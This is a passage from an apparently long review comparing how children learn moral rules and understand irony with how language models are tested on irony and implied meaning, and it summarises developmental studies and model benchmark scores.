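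Smetana et al. (2012) put the age at which children make the distinction at three, and more reliably four. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies in support of such early moral judgement, and gives the example of three-year-olds who accept calling a teacher by her first name if she agrees to it. Children act on the distinction too. According to *Young Children and Adults Show Differential Arousal to Moral and Conventional Transgressions*, three-year-olds protest when a puppet tries to opt out of a moral rule but not when it opts out of a conventional one. A child who had memorised a list of forbidden acts would have no basis for any of this. (Researchers have since tested components inside language models against the same distinction.)

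The main dispute is whether the test identifies morality in general or only a Western, harm-centred version of it. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked Americans in Chicago and Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong with this, but the Indians thought it a serious offence and, on Shweder's version of the questions, a moral one. Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants believed the meal would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation, and so do terrible harm. If they are right, a reader who didn't know about this belief would mistake a rule against harm for a rule about diet, an error that more reading could correct.

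Jonathan Haidt tried to answer the reply by using acts designed to be harmless, such as a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. He asked people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities whether anyone was hurt. Many still treated the acts as moral offences, and wealth affected their answers more than country did. But Haidt asked whether the person should be punished, which Turiel's school doesn't accept as a test, and he left out the question about authority. Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later used questions much closer to Turiel's and found that people gave moral-type answers about many acts they called harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the matter as unsettled. It also reports that studies of adult wrongs such as whipping and slavery found departures from the expected pattern, though critics dispute the studies' methods.

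A recent study raises a doubt about the playground cases. In *No Fair!*, Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026) asked 30 American four-year-olds whether an act would be okay if the teacher allowed it. The children said it would still not be okay in 70% of answers about hitting and similar harms, 68% about taking more than a fair share, and 64% about breaches such as wearing pyjamas to school. Those figures are too close to show a difference, although the same children did rate hitting as worse than wearing pyjamas. The researchers asked about permission only when a child had already called the act bad, so the answers about pyjamas may have come from the children who take them most seriously. A sample of 30 also cannot outweigh the earlier studies. Still, anyone who puts Turiel's questions to a language model should allow for the possibility that four-year-olds answer them unevenly.

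### From rebukes to rules

Turiel thought that children could work out that hitting is wrong without being told. A child sees the victim cry, remembers what being hit feels like, compares this with what would have happened otherwise, and concludes that people shouldn't hit. Dahl describes an experiment that fits this account well. Preschoolers watched someone perform an unfamiliar action. They regarded it as a moral offence when it hurt a puppet, but as a breach of convention or no offence at all when it only made a box emit a sound. An adult forbade the action in both cases, so the difference in the children's judgments came from its visible consequence.

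The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a gap in Turiel's account, which is that "people shouldn't hit" doesn't follow logically from preferring that the victim be unharmed. The account is partly encouraging for a learner that has only text, because writing is full of descriptions of what hurts people and how much. But such a learner has no pain of its own to compare with these descriptions, so it has to infer how much pain matters from how people write about it.

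If children learn rules mainly from what happens when they break them, a model that learns only from text is at a disadvantage. In *Rational rules* (2021), the philosopher Nichols denies that children mainly learn this way, because parents can simply tell a child the rule instead of training her by punishment. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, partly agrees but thinks feedback may teach the exceptions. Parents tell children not to lie but seldom list which lies are acceptable. Over the years, a child notices that nobody punishes white lies and that being told one often doesn't hurt much. If May is right, a model without such experience should know the rule against lying but apply it too rigidly, except where people have written the exceptions down.

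Nichols's own explanation is statistical. It relies on what he calls the size principle, which says that the smallest hypothesis that fits the evidence is the best guess. May illustrates it with a friend who picks one die from a set of dice with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times without getting more than five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but any particular sequence of such numbers is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as probable with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

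Rules can have the same structure. A rule about promises might forbid only breaking one's own, or it might also forbid standing by while others break theirs. Suppose, for illustration, that under the wider rule adults would object to both kinds of violation equally often. The chance that five objections in a row would all concern breaking one's own promise would then be (½)⁵, or 1 in 32. Under the narrower rule, all five would be certain to concern that. A child who hears those five objections has good reason to prefer the narrower rule, although nobody has told her that standing by is allowed.

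People need even less evidence than this. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), found that participants inferred the narrower kind of rule from a single example of someone deliberately causing the forbidden outcome. On the figures above, one example would favour that rule by only two to one, so people must already expect rules of that kind. Ayars and Nichols, in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), suggest that people learn this expectation because most rules they have met concern what people do and not what they allow, though an innate bias would produce the same behaviour.

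The evidence from children is more mixed. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 120 children aged five to eight violations of an unfamiliar rule, drawn from one of two invented groups, and asked whether the rule also applied to the other group. Seven- and eight-year-olds took account of the statistics of these examples, while younger children mostly applied the rule to everybody. Children usually pass Turiel's test years before age seven, so they probably don't first learn that hitting differs from wearing pyjamas through this kind of statistical reasoning.

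Other statistical accounts cover different parts of morality. Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) propose that children observe a few moral judgements and infer how much weight the people around them give to different people's interests. In *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people treat agreement as evidence that a moral claim holds universally, which might explain why "stealing is wrong" seems more absolute than "don't marry your cousin".

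This should help a model that learns from text, because the raw material for learning moral rules consists largely of sentences in which somebody objects to something. The model's training text also contains far more moral disagreement than a child hears at home. But the size principle works only if the examples are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. Parents object to whatever the child has just done, while newspapers select what will interest readers. A model that learned about broken promises mainly from scandals might infer that the rule against breaking promises doesn't cover missing a lunch. May adds that if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them, this would be some evidence against Nichols.

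Children may also have part of morality before caregivers teach it. Edward Royzman and colleagues suggest that humans have an inborn prohibition on harming people, which gives special force to any taught rule about harm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and that infants have preferred puppets that help to puppets that hinder, though researchers now debate whether the puppet result replicates. If a model made errors because it lacked such a starting point, its lack of a social childhood would not be the cause, and giving it a caregiver would not necessarily correct the errors.

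### From "is" to "ought"

Children make systematic moral errors even when they grow up among people who correct them. Partington and colleagues describe experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues in which children learned that one invented group, the Hibbles, eats red berries and another, the Glerks, eats purple ones. Most children between three and twelve said it was "not okay" for a Glerk to eat red berries, and the youngest were especially likely to say so. The children had heard only what each group does (a descriptive norm), but they treated it as a rule about what its members should do (a prescriptive norm).

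A child who makes the berry mistake thinks that conduct is wrong because it is unusual. A model trained on too many sermons would make the reverse mistake, taking "a good person always keeps promises" for a statistic and treating wrongdoing as rare.

Roberts and colleagues think that learning what a group usually does makes children disapprove of exceptions more or less automatically. Partington and colleagues allow for a more charitable explanation, in which children take a general description as a sign that there is a rule. Adults give children reason to do this when they phrase orders as descriptions. For example, one of the explanations Dahl recorded under "rule" was "We don't run in the stairs", which a mother says because a child is running in the stairs. A child who has learned to hear such sentences as orders may hear a description of which berries a group eats the same way. In that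 case, correcting children as they misbehave would help cause them to mistake descriptions for rules. Adults respond to descriptions in a similar way. May notes that telling people that more of their fellow citizens are becoming vegetarian reduces how much meat they eat.

### Feedback that comes with learning

The home recordings cannot show that correction is necessary. Every mother in Dahl's study corrected her child, and the sample was too small to tell whether children learned to distinguish harm from mess sooner when their mothers distinguished the two more sharply. Dahl recommends that larger studies make this comparison. His families were also unusually well educated, and 77% of the parents had a college degree.

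Communities differ a good deal in how they treat very young children. Dahl cites the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who noted that the Inuit families she lived with rarely corrected small children's misbehaviour explicitly, and mentions similar reports of indulgent adults elsewhere. Yet most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. So children can probably learn this without a mother telling them "Don't hit your brother" in their second year. They still grow up around people who cry when hurt and react in other ways, so studies of ordinary families can't show whether children would learn it without those reactions.

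## How children come to understand irony, exaggeration and stories

Most children know that hitting is wrong years before they can reliably tell when "Thanks for your help" is meant as a complaint. Researchers disagree about when children begin to understand irony. *Irony and Perspective-Taking in Children* (Köder and Falkum, 2021) cites studies that found the first signs of understanding at three or four, others that found success only from about six, and one in which thirteen-year-olds still did poorly. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers test for understanding.

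### What counts as understanding

For *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony*, Zhao, Jiang and Gai (2026) told 168 children in Changchun, China, a story about two friends. Xiaohong has built a tower of blocks, and when Xiaoming adds one more, the tower collapses. Xiaohong says, "You did a great job," or in another version, "Thank you very much." The researchers asked the children whether she was satisfied with him, whether she was praising or criticising him, and why she said it.

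| Age | Saw that she was dissatisfied | Saw that she was criticising him | Could explain the remark, at least roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59% | 42% | 2% |
| 7 | 52% | 44% | 19% |
| 8 | 75% | 59% | 16% |
| 10 | 85% | 83% | 40% |

A researcher who asked only about Xiaohong's feelings would conclude that most six-year-olds understand irony, but if the researcher required an explanation, even most ten-year-olds would seem not to understand it.

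Few children seem to have been guessing about her feelings and her meaning, although the six-year-olds' scores were not far from chance. Each question had two possible answers, so a child who guessed would be right half the time. But across all ages, 152 of the 168 children gave the same answer about her feelings for both versions of the story, which suggests that those who got it wrong usually had a settled, mistaken reading. The versions were so alike, however, that some children may simply have repeated themselves. Of the 48 six-year-olds, 43 understood a story in which one character tried to mislead another, so they already knew that people say things they don't believe, but they had trouble with a speaker who doesn't expect to be believed.

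Simpler materials help children understand irony. Banasik-Jemielniak and Bokus (2019), in *Children's Comprehension of Irony*, tested 231 Polish children aged four to six with very short stories, easy words and a marked tone of voice. In one story, a mother and son miss their bus in the rain and she says, "We are so lucky today!" Children touched one of two pictures to show what the speaker meant, and the four-year-olds averaged 81%. It isn't clear whether that figure covers only the six ironic stories or also six literal ones, which the children found easy. If it covers all twelve, and they got every literal one right, they scored about 62% on irony, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only 4% of the four-year-olds gave at least one explanation that mentioned the speaker's state of mind or called the remark a joke or sarcasm, compared with 38% of the six-year-olds.

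Smith and Glenwright (2025) argue in their review, *The importance of intonation for children’s understanding of verbal irony*, that each choice a researcher makes when testing a child can hide or reveal what the child understands. A long question strains the child's memory, and an open question requires the child to put the answer into words. A choice between two answers avoids both problems but lets children succeed by ruling one out. Pictures of faces can also mislead, because a five-year-old may see a scale from "very nice" to "very mean" as simply happy faces and angry ones.

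Memory seems to matter for understanding irony. Oshchepkova, Kartushina and Kovyazina (2025), in *Understanding of ironic and literal utterances in 4–9-year-old typically developing children*, tested 267 Russian children. Older children understood irony better, and so did those who were good at repeating sentences, the study's measure of auditory memory. The researchers found no reliable effect of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend, after accounting for age and the other skills. But each child heard only three ironic remarks, too few to rule out a modest effect, and some earlier studies did find a link. Part of what children gain between four and nine may be the ability to keep a story in mind until they hear the ironic remark. A language model has the whole story in its input, so one that outscores six-year-olds doesn't necessarily understand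 more about people.

### How children get it wrong

When children in Changchun misjudged both Xiaohong's feelings and her meaning, they usually took her words as sincere. Some changed the story so that her words would make sense. One six-year-old explained that Xiaohong had wanted to knock the tower down all along but hadn't wanted to do it herself, so she was pleased with Xiaoming. Another noticed the contradiction but couldn't explain it, and asked why Xiaohong would say Xiaoming had done a great job when she ought to be unhappy.

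Children who recognised that she was unhappy often made a subtler mistake. A seven-year-old thought she was pretending to praise Xiaoming because he might stop playing with her if she criticised him. An eight-year-old correctly said that she was angry and criticising him, but then explained that she was deceiving him.

How often children mistake irony for sincerity or deceit depends heavily on the test. Zhao and colleagues compare two earlier studies. In one, children were asked whether the speaker believed the remark and wanted the listener to believe it, and about 72% of their responses to sarcasm were classified as taking the speaker to be deceptive. In the other, children were asked to explain what the speaker intended. Of the responses that missed the sarcasm, about 70% were classified as taking the speaker to be sincere and only 22% as taking the speaker to be lying.

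Children who grow up among people who tease and correct them still make systematic errors for years, many of them from taking words literally. So if a language model also leaned towards literal readings, that alone would not suggest that it lacked a social upbringing. A comparison with older children and adults, who have mostly stopped making this mistake, would be more informative.

Children who misunderstand irony can also form lasting false beliefs. Zhao and colleagues describe research on educational television in which ironic descriptions of unfamiliar objects gave children false ideas about them, and later corrections didn't always remove those ideas.

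### Broken rules and tone of voice

Köder and Falkum tested whether the kind of rule somebody has broken and the speaker's tone of voice help children notice irony. They played 12 illustrated stories to 183 Norwegian children aged three to eight. In each story a parent says what he or she expects, the child in the story does or doesn't do it, and the parent comments. When a boy called Emil leaves his room in a mess, for example, his mother might say, "That's great! You have really tidied up!" Half the ironic recordings used a deadpan voice and half a mock-enthusiastic one, and each child heard only one kind. The researchers then asked the children whether the parent felt happy or angry inside, and the children could answer by pointing to a happy or an angry face.

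Three-year-olds did worse than chance on irony because they mostly chose the happy face. Four- and five-year-olds performed at chance, six-year-olds were mostly right, and seven- and eight-year-olds did almost as well as adults. Every age group did well on sincere praise and criticism.

The kind of rule broken in the story made a difference only for the four- and five-year-olds. They understood irony better when the child in the story had broken a moral rule, such as not hurting others, than when he had skipped washing his hands or ignored his mother's taste in clothes. Their odds of answering correctly were about 2.7 times as high. Children of this age generally treat harm as more serious than a breach of custom, so praise for harming someone may seem more obviously out of place to them. The effect was statistically weak, however, and Köder and Falkum say it needs replication.

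The two voices made no difference to children's answers. Both were ironic, and adults who heard the recordings without the stories recognised them as such. No child heard Emil's mother praise the mess in a sincerely happy voice, so the result doesn't show that tone is unimportant.

The researchers also tracked where children looked. During most of an ironic remark, even three- to five-year-olds looked more at the angry face than at the happy one. After it ended, they looked at the faces much as they did after sincere praise. Köder and Falkum conclude that young children pick up signs of displeasure but then give more weight to the words, rather than naively mistaking irony for praise. That is possible, but anyone who had just seen Emil's room would expect his mother to be cross, even if they noticed nothing odd about what she said.

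Studies that compare an ironic tone of voice with a neutral one have had mixed results on how much the ironic tone helps children understand irony. Smith and Glenwright describe French-speaking five-year-olds who understood irony only when they heard an ironic tone, but also English- and French-speaking eight-year-olds who apparently ignored tone. Ironic tone also varies by language, and speakers tend to lower their pitch for irony in English and raise it in French. Cantonese uses pitch to distinguish words, which leaves less room to signal irony through intonation. Cantonese-speaking children aged eight to twelve did not understand irony from intonation alone, but did well when the sentence ended in a particle that signalled it. Such a particle is part of the wording, so writing can preserve it.

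Children can also understand some irony from text alone. Zhong and Liu (2026), in *Children's Processing of Written Ironic Praise and Ironic Criticism*, gave short written stories to 96 children in Shanghai aged seven to eleven. The children understood ironic criticism, such as calling a bad painting good, better than ironic praise, such as calling a fine shot terrible. They also spent longer rereading when they met ironic praise. Their accuracy did not reliably improve with age. Zhong and Liu suggest that ironic criticism is easier partly because children meet it more often. If so, children have a weakness we would expect in a learner that relies on familiar patterns, and a model with the same weakness would not differ from them in kind. But these children had already heard spoken irony for years, so the study can't show whether they could have learned irony from print.

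### Irony at home

One ten-year-old in Changchun explained Xiaohong's remark by comparing her with the child's own mother. The mother had once told the child to keep playing a video game, since that was the way to become successful and never have to go to school again. If children learn irony from remarks like this, children whose parents use more irony should understand it better.

Banasik-Jemielniak, Bosacki and colleagues (2020), in *Wonderful! We've just missed the bus*, looked for this pattern in 46 Warsaw families with an eight-year-old. They gave 46 mothers and 41 fathers a list of situations, each with an ironic comment, and asked how likely they would be to say it to their child. The children heard three stories and explained what an ironic speaker meant. About four-fifths got all three right, so the researchers divided the children into those who did and those who made any mistake.

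Mothers of children with perfect scores reported being more ready to use irony than mothers of the other children. The researchers found no such association for fathers. They suggest that mothers in Poland spend more time with children, and cite an earlier study in which mothers used irony to correct bad behaviour while fathers used it to tease. The questionnaire may have favoured the kind of irony mothers use, since it included comments about washing hands before meals. Only about nine children made a mistake, so the estimates for both parents are too rough to establish that mothers matter more. Neither group of children did better on a test of social understanding, which included working out what characters thought and felt.

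The association could also arise because parents are more ironic with a child who already understands irony. Verbally skilled parents may also have verbally skilled children for reasons other than the parents' irony. The researchers asked parents what they would say but didn't record what they said. Even if mothers' irony does teach children, it could do so by providing examples, which a novel can also provide. To show that children need the exchange itself, researchers would have to compare children who are the target of ironic remarks with children who only overhear them.

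### Exaggeration

Researchers have much less evidence about exaggeration, partly because many of them count it as irony. Köder and Falkum object that studies of "irony" often include hyperbole, understatement, parody and rhetorical questions, which may require different abilities and develop at different ages. Banasik-Jemielniak and Bokus cite work by Winner and colleagues in which children found both hyperbole and sarcasm easier to understand than understatement. This finding shows which forms are harder, but not the age at which children understand exaggeration.

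The usual questions about irony are about the speaker, so they would also miss the most important mistake, a false belief about the world. A child who took the columnist's "everybody lies" literally could correctly choose the angry face for her and still come to believe that everyone is a liar. A useful test would also have to ask about the world, as Kao and colleagues did when they asked adults what the kettle had really cost.

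### Deaf children of hearing parents

Deafness in a hearing family is the closest researchers can come to an experiment on how missing conversation affects children's understanding of irony. Deaf children whose parents sign fluently can take part in conversation from birth, including conversation about thoughts and feelings. Those with hearing parents often start to sign late or rely on speech they only partly hear, so they miss much of what people around them say.

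Meristo and Surian (2025), in *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, review how deafness affects children's theory of mind. In the standard test, Sally puts something away and leaves, and Anne moves it while Sally is gone. A child passes by saying that Sally will look where she left it. In a study of 26 deaf Australian children, who were ten and a half years old on average and nearly all had hearing parents, only 35% passed both versions of the test. Children with typical hearing start to pass such tests at about four or five.

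Deafness itself does not seem to be the reason. In a follow-up study that used three tests of this kind, deaf children who had grown up with a signing relative at home passed an average of 2.73, hearing children aged four and a half passed 2.52, and deaf children who had learned to sign late passed 1.44. These two groups of deaf children did not differ significantly in age, non-verbal intelligence or their teachers' ratings of their language.

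Conversation outside the home may also matter. In a study of older children in Estonia and Sweden, native signers whose schools taught in both sign and speech scored 82% on a set of harder tests, the same as hearing children. Native signers at schools that taught through speech scored 56%, about the same as late signers. The children were not randomly assigned to schools, so the difference might have other causes. Some studies find delays in children with cochlear implants, devices that stimulate the hearing nerve directly, but one found almost no difference between hearing children and those who received implants at around their first birthday.

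Only one study in the review tested sarcasm. Marschark and colleagues gave 94 deaf and 41 hearing college students stories in which, for example, someone calls it a lovely day for a picnic when it is raining. The hearing students were better at recognising and explaining the sarcasm. But early conversation appeared to give no advantage. The nine native signers did not differ significantly from the other deaf students, and the age at which students learned to sign didn't predict their scores.

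This result goes against the idea that early conversation is what matters, but it is weak evidence. Nine people is a very small group. The tests were probably written, so they may have penalised students who read less well, including native signers, whose first language is not the language of the test. The hearing students also did better on simple factual questions about the sarcasm stories, and the analysis included students who got those questions wrong, so some of them may have misunderstood the story rather than the sarcasm.

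Meristo and Surian discuss other explanations for deaf children's delays. Children with little practice in conversation might misunderstand the test question, or they might have the concept of a false belief but be slow to apply it. The cause might also lie partly in the brain. In one study of children born blind, those whose blindness had a cause in the nervous system had delays in theory of mind, but those whose blindness had a cause in the eye did not, although both groups had missed the same visual experience. No study has made the equivalent comparison among deaf children.

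Training experiments come closer to showing cause and effect. In *Training deaf college students to improve their theory of mind*, Wu, Liu and Zhang (2024) randomly assigned 80 students to two kinds of discussion group, which met four times over a month. Both used the same stories, but one discussed what the characters thought and felt and the other discussed physical details. On a test using wordless comic strips, students who had discussed thoughts and feelings improved from 60% to about 70% at choosing the ending that made sense of a character's intentions, and they kept nearly all of that gain two months later. The other group stayed at about 61%. So conversation about minds can improve theory of mind even in adulthood. The study didn't test whether it also improved the students' understanding of sarcasm, and neither the Russian nor the Polish study of hearing children found a link between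 theory of mind and understanding sarcasm.

The evidence about talk at home is only correlational. Pluta, Krysztofiak and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind and Parental Mental-State Talk in Children with CIs*, recorded parents reading a picture book with their children. Among 39 deaf children with cochlear implants, those whose parents talked more about emotions had higher theory-of-mind scores, even after the researchers adjusted for age and grammar. The researchers found no such link among 52 hearing children. Talk at home may matter most to children who can't pick up much elsewhere. However, the scores came from questionnaires that the same parents filled in about their own children.

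These studies bear on whether social learning is a cause because they compare children who are alike in many ways but have had different amounts of conversation. They are a weak analogy for language models, though. A deaf child in a hearing family who learns to sign late has had too little language, but she sees faces, gets hugged and told off, and cares what happens next. A language model has had far more language than any child and none of these experiences. If late signers struggle despite having them, then faces and a personal stake aren't enough, and late signers may need more talk about what people think and feel, which novels are full of. Meristo and Surian also stress the importance of overhearing, which gives a child language about minds without anyone replying to her. But late signers miss both overheard talk and conversations of their own, and none of these studies separates the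 effects of the two.

### Learning from stories

Adults also use stories to teach children how to behave, with uneven results. In *Moral Stories Can Promote Honesty in Chinese Young Children*, Sai, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had five- and six-year-olds guess what a toy was from its sound. An experimenter told each child not to turn round and look, then left the room. All 108 children in the analysis peeked. When she came back, she read the child one of three stories and asked whether the child had looked.

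Eight percent of children confessed after hearing a story that had nothing to do with honesty, compared with 36% after one in which a boy admitted picking his uncle's flowers and his uncle praised him. After a story in which a father punished his son for lying, 14% confessed, which was not reliably different from the rate after the unrelated story. In a second experiment, the experimenter told some children that she would be happy if they told the truth, and 14% of those who had peeked confessed. When she read the flower story first and then said the same thing, 37% confessed, so her appeal seems to have added nothing to the story's effect.

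The researchers had checked that the children understood the stories and excluded the few who didn't. Many children could therefore explain why the father punished his son and then tell a lie a minute later. Children can understand a story's moral without acting on it, just as what a model learns from a text can differ from how it interprets that text.

It is also unclear what the children learned from the successful story. They may have come to value honesty more, or they may only have concluded that adults are kind to children who own up. Sai and colleagues suggest that the story about punishment failed because it left children worried about getting into trouble, and that explanation fits the second possibility rather well. The experimenter asked her question straight after the story, so the results don't show whether any child was more honest the following week.

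Similar experiments elsewhere have had mixed results. In Canada, about half of the children confessed after a story in which honesty had good consequences, against roughly 30% after a neutral one. A study in Romania found no effect from either kind of moral story. In Singapore, a moral story made three- and four-year-olds more honest but not five- and six-year-olds. Another study found that stories increased honesty only when the experimenter encouraged children to be like the hero.

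The kind of character might explain some of the failures. Sai and colleagues used stories from Chinese tradition about named boys in ordinary families, and they note that some of the unsuccessful studies used an imaginary prince. *The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information*, a review of learning from picture books, suggests that children who can tell fantasy from reality may decide that what happens in an unrealistic story doesn't apply to them. If so, children should learn less about honesty from a truthful fox than from a truthful child, even though many of the books adults choose for moral lessons are about animals. They should also be less likely to copy a fox who steals.

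The review describes research in which children as old as third grade, at about eight, had trouble identifying the moral theme of a story they had heard. Asked to choose, they often picked an answer that shared surface details with the story. For instance, a child who had just heard about a girl returning a lost purse might match it with another story about a purse rather than one about a boy who admits to breaking a window.

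## Tests of irony, exaggeration and implied meaning in language models

Researchers test language models on irony much as they test children, with a short story, a remark and a question about what the speaker meant. The model usually picks its answer from a list. Researchers design the wrong answers so that a model's mistakes can show whether it took the remark literally or failed to follow the story.

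### One question and its four answers

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, took their questions from PragMega, a collection that researchers wrote to study how people differ in understanding implied meaning. In one question, Stefan and Kim keep fighting in the back of the car on a holiday. Their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The reader has to choose what he wanted to convey (the answers are slightly reworded here):

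| Answer | Label |
|---|---|
| He is tired of listening to the children argue | Correct |
| He enjoys listening to them fight | Literal |
| The air conditioning is keeping them cool | Associative |
| He has remembered his wife's birthday | Non-sequitur |

The associative answer is based on something the words might suggest, such as a pleasant temperature, and the non-sequitur is unrelated to the story. If a model guessed at random, about a third of its errors would be literal, so a much higher share suggests a systematic error.

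In an extreme case, Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues showed Mistral-7B, a small model, the story of the teacher who calls a pupil "really sharp" after the pupil did badly in her entrance test. The model gave a probability of 0.99 to the answer that the pupil is smart.

Hu and colleagues point out that people vary a good deal in how they use and understand non-literal language, so the "correct" answer is only the reading that the test's writers consider normal.

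### Scores from 2022 to 2025

Hu and colleagues tested seven models that are long out of date. The best two did well overall, and when they were wrong they mostly chose the literal answer, as people did. But the models struggled with irony, humour and remarks that flout Grice's maxims.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people. According to the review *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, GPT-4 recognised irony better than people did, while GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B did worse. GPT-4 had trouble with faux pas, remarks that offend someone by accident. Follow-up tests suggested that it could make the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it, which would make its mistakes closer to errors of reporting than of interpretation. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues,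 2024), a broader set of tests, still found that models did worse than people, especially where the answer depended on context.

By 2025 the best models made few mistakes on questions like the one about the father. *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (Brglez and Vintar, 2025) adapted PragMega's irony, metaphor and joke questions into Slovene. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered all the joke and metaphor questions correctly, and 96% or 97% of the irony questions, depending on the language of the instructions. The researchers didn't give these questions to people.

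They did give people a second, harder set, in which the reader has to work out what a remark implies or recognise that it is sincere. Volunteers returned 57 questionnaires and averaged about 85%, against 81% or 82% for GPT-5. GPT-5 did about as well as people on remarks that break the maxim against saying what is false, which include irony and metaphor. It also got 97% or 98% of the sincere remarks right. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues had found that a method that made much smaller models better at irony also made them more likely to treat sincere remarks as insincere, but GPT-5 didn't have this problem.

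GPT-5 was clearly weaker on remarks that imply something by giving too little or too much information. People got over 80% of these right, while GPT-5 got between 66% and 69%. In one example, a woman from the city spends her holiday in a forest cabin. When a friend asks how it was, she says that it was so green. The answer choices include that the holiday didn't impress her and that she planted a lot of trees. Plenty of people would say the same about a holiday they enjoyed, so even a careful reader might hesitate.

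Brglez and Vintar note that GPT-5's average in Slovene is about the same as GPT-4's earlier average on the Korean version, and wonder whether models have improved much since. But the tests were in different languages, and people averaged 85%, so many of the questions probably don't have an answer everyone would accept.

### Irony from television

The most detailed recent comparison uses television dialogue as well as invented stories. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on 1,886 questions, half in English and half in Mandarin Chinese. In each language, 165 questions are written scenarios from PragMega or Chinese adaptations of them. Another 718 ask whether a short reply means yes or no, as when someone asked whether they are a morning person replies, "I'm more of a night owl."

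The last 60 questions come from situation comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* in English and *My Own Swordsman* in Chinese, with 20 each on irony, humour and flouted maxims. In one irony question, a man with a stiff neck says he relishes the thought of a stranger rubbing oil on him. The researchers shortened the scenes and changed the characters' names but kept the wording of the dialogue. Ten native speakers of each language, all from the University of Cambridge, answered the television questions.

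The table gives the percentage of irony questions that each model got right, averaged over three wordings of the instructions.

| | English, written | English, television | Chinese, written | Chinese, television |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 96 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 85 | 81 | 78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77 | 50 | 76 | 85 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65 | 48 | 63 | 35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52 | 47 | 53 | 33 |
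| Llama-3-8B | 53 | 35 | 53 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51 | 35 | 43 | 42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 49 | 40 | 60 | 30 |
| Native speakers | not tested | 85 | not tested | 90 |

Gemini-3.5-Flash beat the native speakers in both languages, but only by two scenes out of 20 in English and one out of 20 in Chinese. Llama-3.3-70B, a large model that anyone can download, got fewer than half of the English television scenes right. Stronger models are now in use, so the best ones can probably do better than the table shows.

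Averaged over irony, humour and maxims, every model did worse on television dialogue than on written scenarios, although a few did better on irony alone. The native speakers did well on the irony and maxims scenes, so those scenes weren't just obscure. Cao and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty combining information from several turns of a conversation. A written scenario usually mentions just the facts that make the remark ironic, as do the stories researchers tell six-year-olds. Television dialogue is closer to what the children hear at home.

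Models also did better in their developers' main working language. Over all the tasks, the Gemini and Llama models averaged 66% in English and 56% in Chinese, while the Qwen and DeepSeek models averaged 67% in English and 71% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues suggest that differences in training text may be the reason, since only about 8% of the Llama 3 data was multilingual. None of the eight models learned either language as a child does, so this pattern fits the view that training on more text improves how well a model reads. The evidence is weak because the developers' methods differ in many other ways.

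### How many of the errors are literal

The table below shows which wrong answers to questions about irony in television scenes models and people chose. The error counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Errors | Literal | Associative | Non-sequitur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, eight models | 219 | 54% | 42% | 3% |
| English, ten people | 29 | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Chinese, eight models | 229 | 76% | 15% | 9% |
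| Chinese, ten people | 20 | 15% | 50% | 35% |

The difference in English is small. People's 45% is 13 of 29 errors, and three more literal answers would have closed the gap. The difference in Chinese is too large to explain by chance alone, but people's 15% is 3 of only 20 errors, and one confused participant or a couple of odd scenes could account for many of those 20.

These shares also don't show how often each group went wrong. Out of all their answers, the models on average took irony literally 25% of the time in English and 36% in Chinese, compared with 6.5% and 1.5% for adults.

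However, strong and weak models differ greatly from one another. In Cao and colleagues' results for the three kinds of television question combined, literal answers made up 47% of Gemini-3.5-Flash's errors in English and 17% in Chinese, compared with averages of about 42% and 15% for people. Gemini made only 24 errors in English and 18 in Chinese, so these figures are rough, but they give little sign that it favours literal readings more than people do. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the next best model, the share was close to people's in English, at 49%, but much higher in Chinese, at 66%.

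If models misread irony because they had no social childhood, Gemini should misread it too. Its scores are therefore evidence against the strong claim that a system can't learn to recognise irony without such a childhood. They don't show why Gemini did better than the Llama models, because its pretraining and post-training both differ from theirs, and Google doesn't disclose enough about either.

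When the models got irony questions wrong on the written scenarios, they chose the literal answer 94% of the time in English and 85% in Chinese. Cao and colleagues didn't test people on these scenarios, but Hu and colleagues found that people's errors on PragMega were also mostly literal. The literal answer often repeats words from the remark or closely paraphrases it, which may tempt any unsure reader.

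### Asking a model to think first

Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer. To compare instructions, Cao and colleagues switched this off where they could and otherwise kept it to a minimum. The scores above may therefore be lower than the same models would get in normal use.

The researchers tried two kinds of instruction. One told the model to think step by step. The other asked about the speaker's mental state, such as what the speaker thinks, feels or wants beyond the literal meaning of the words. In both cases the model wrote out its reasoning first, then answered the question with that reasoning in its input.

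The two instructions had opposite effects on the share of errors that were literal readings. Telling models to consider the speaker's mental state lowered this share on written scenarios from 79% to 73% in English and from 66% to 60% in Chinese. On television dialogue, the share fell by less than two percentage points. Telling models to reason step by step raised it by one to four points in both languages, on both written scenarios and television dialogue. These figures cover all question types with labelled answers, and the researchers don't report separate figures for irony.

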